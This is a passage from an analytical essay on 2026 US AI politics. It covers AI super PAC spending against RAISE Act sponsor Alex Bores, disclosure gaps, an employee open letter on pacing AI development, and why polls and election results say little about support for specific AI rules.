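The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. About 42% of that, $21.3 million, went on one Democratic race in New York, where Alex Bores, who had introduced the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Think Big, a group funded mostly by Leading the Future, spent over $8 million against him, and he lost in June. OpenAI now lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, yet its president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund the campaign against Bores. OpenAI's public statements are therefore an incomplete guide to its influence. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere, since Brockman gave his own money and both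 OpenAI and Anthropic stress that they are independent of these political groups.

Leading the Future seems to want a single set of AI rules rather than no regulation. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that the group backed Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the June draft with its compulsory audits and three-year limit on state laws.

After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to close general election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Disclosure was patchy on both sides. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and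 a watchdog says this broke federal rules. The network linked to Anthropic took millions from anonymous donors.

### Employees and the public

Employees can disagree with their company's lobbyists. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could hurt, so commercial advantage is an unlikely motive. But the signatories aren't a representative sample of staff, and support for tools to slow development doesn't imply support for audits or strict liability.

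Other signs of concern inside the companies are less formal. VandeHei and Allen cite a November report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon said he had resigned from Anthropic, partly because people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, but one resignation doesn't show what most of his colleagues think.

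Polls show that Americans are worried about AI, but the best-known results are weak evidence of support for particular rules. The Los Angeles Times reported in February 2026 that 58% of US adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center were concerned that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI. Someone could give that answer because of deepfakes, lost jobs or biological weapons. In November, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. This question measures how much the issue mattered to voters, not which rules they support, and it combines AI safety with a dispute over data centres that is largely about electricity bills and land. The poll also covers only people who voted.

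The election results don't show what voters think of AI rules either, because Leading the Future's strategy was to run advertisements about subjects such as immigration and the economy, sometimes without mentioning AI. Bores's defeat therefore doesn't show that voters opposed the RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener's election to Congress doesn't show that they supported SB 53. Pollsters could learn more by asking about a specific measure and its drawbacks, for example whether the government should be able to hold back a new model for 30 days of testing, even if hospitals and businesses had to wait for it too.
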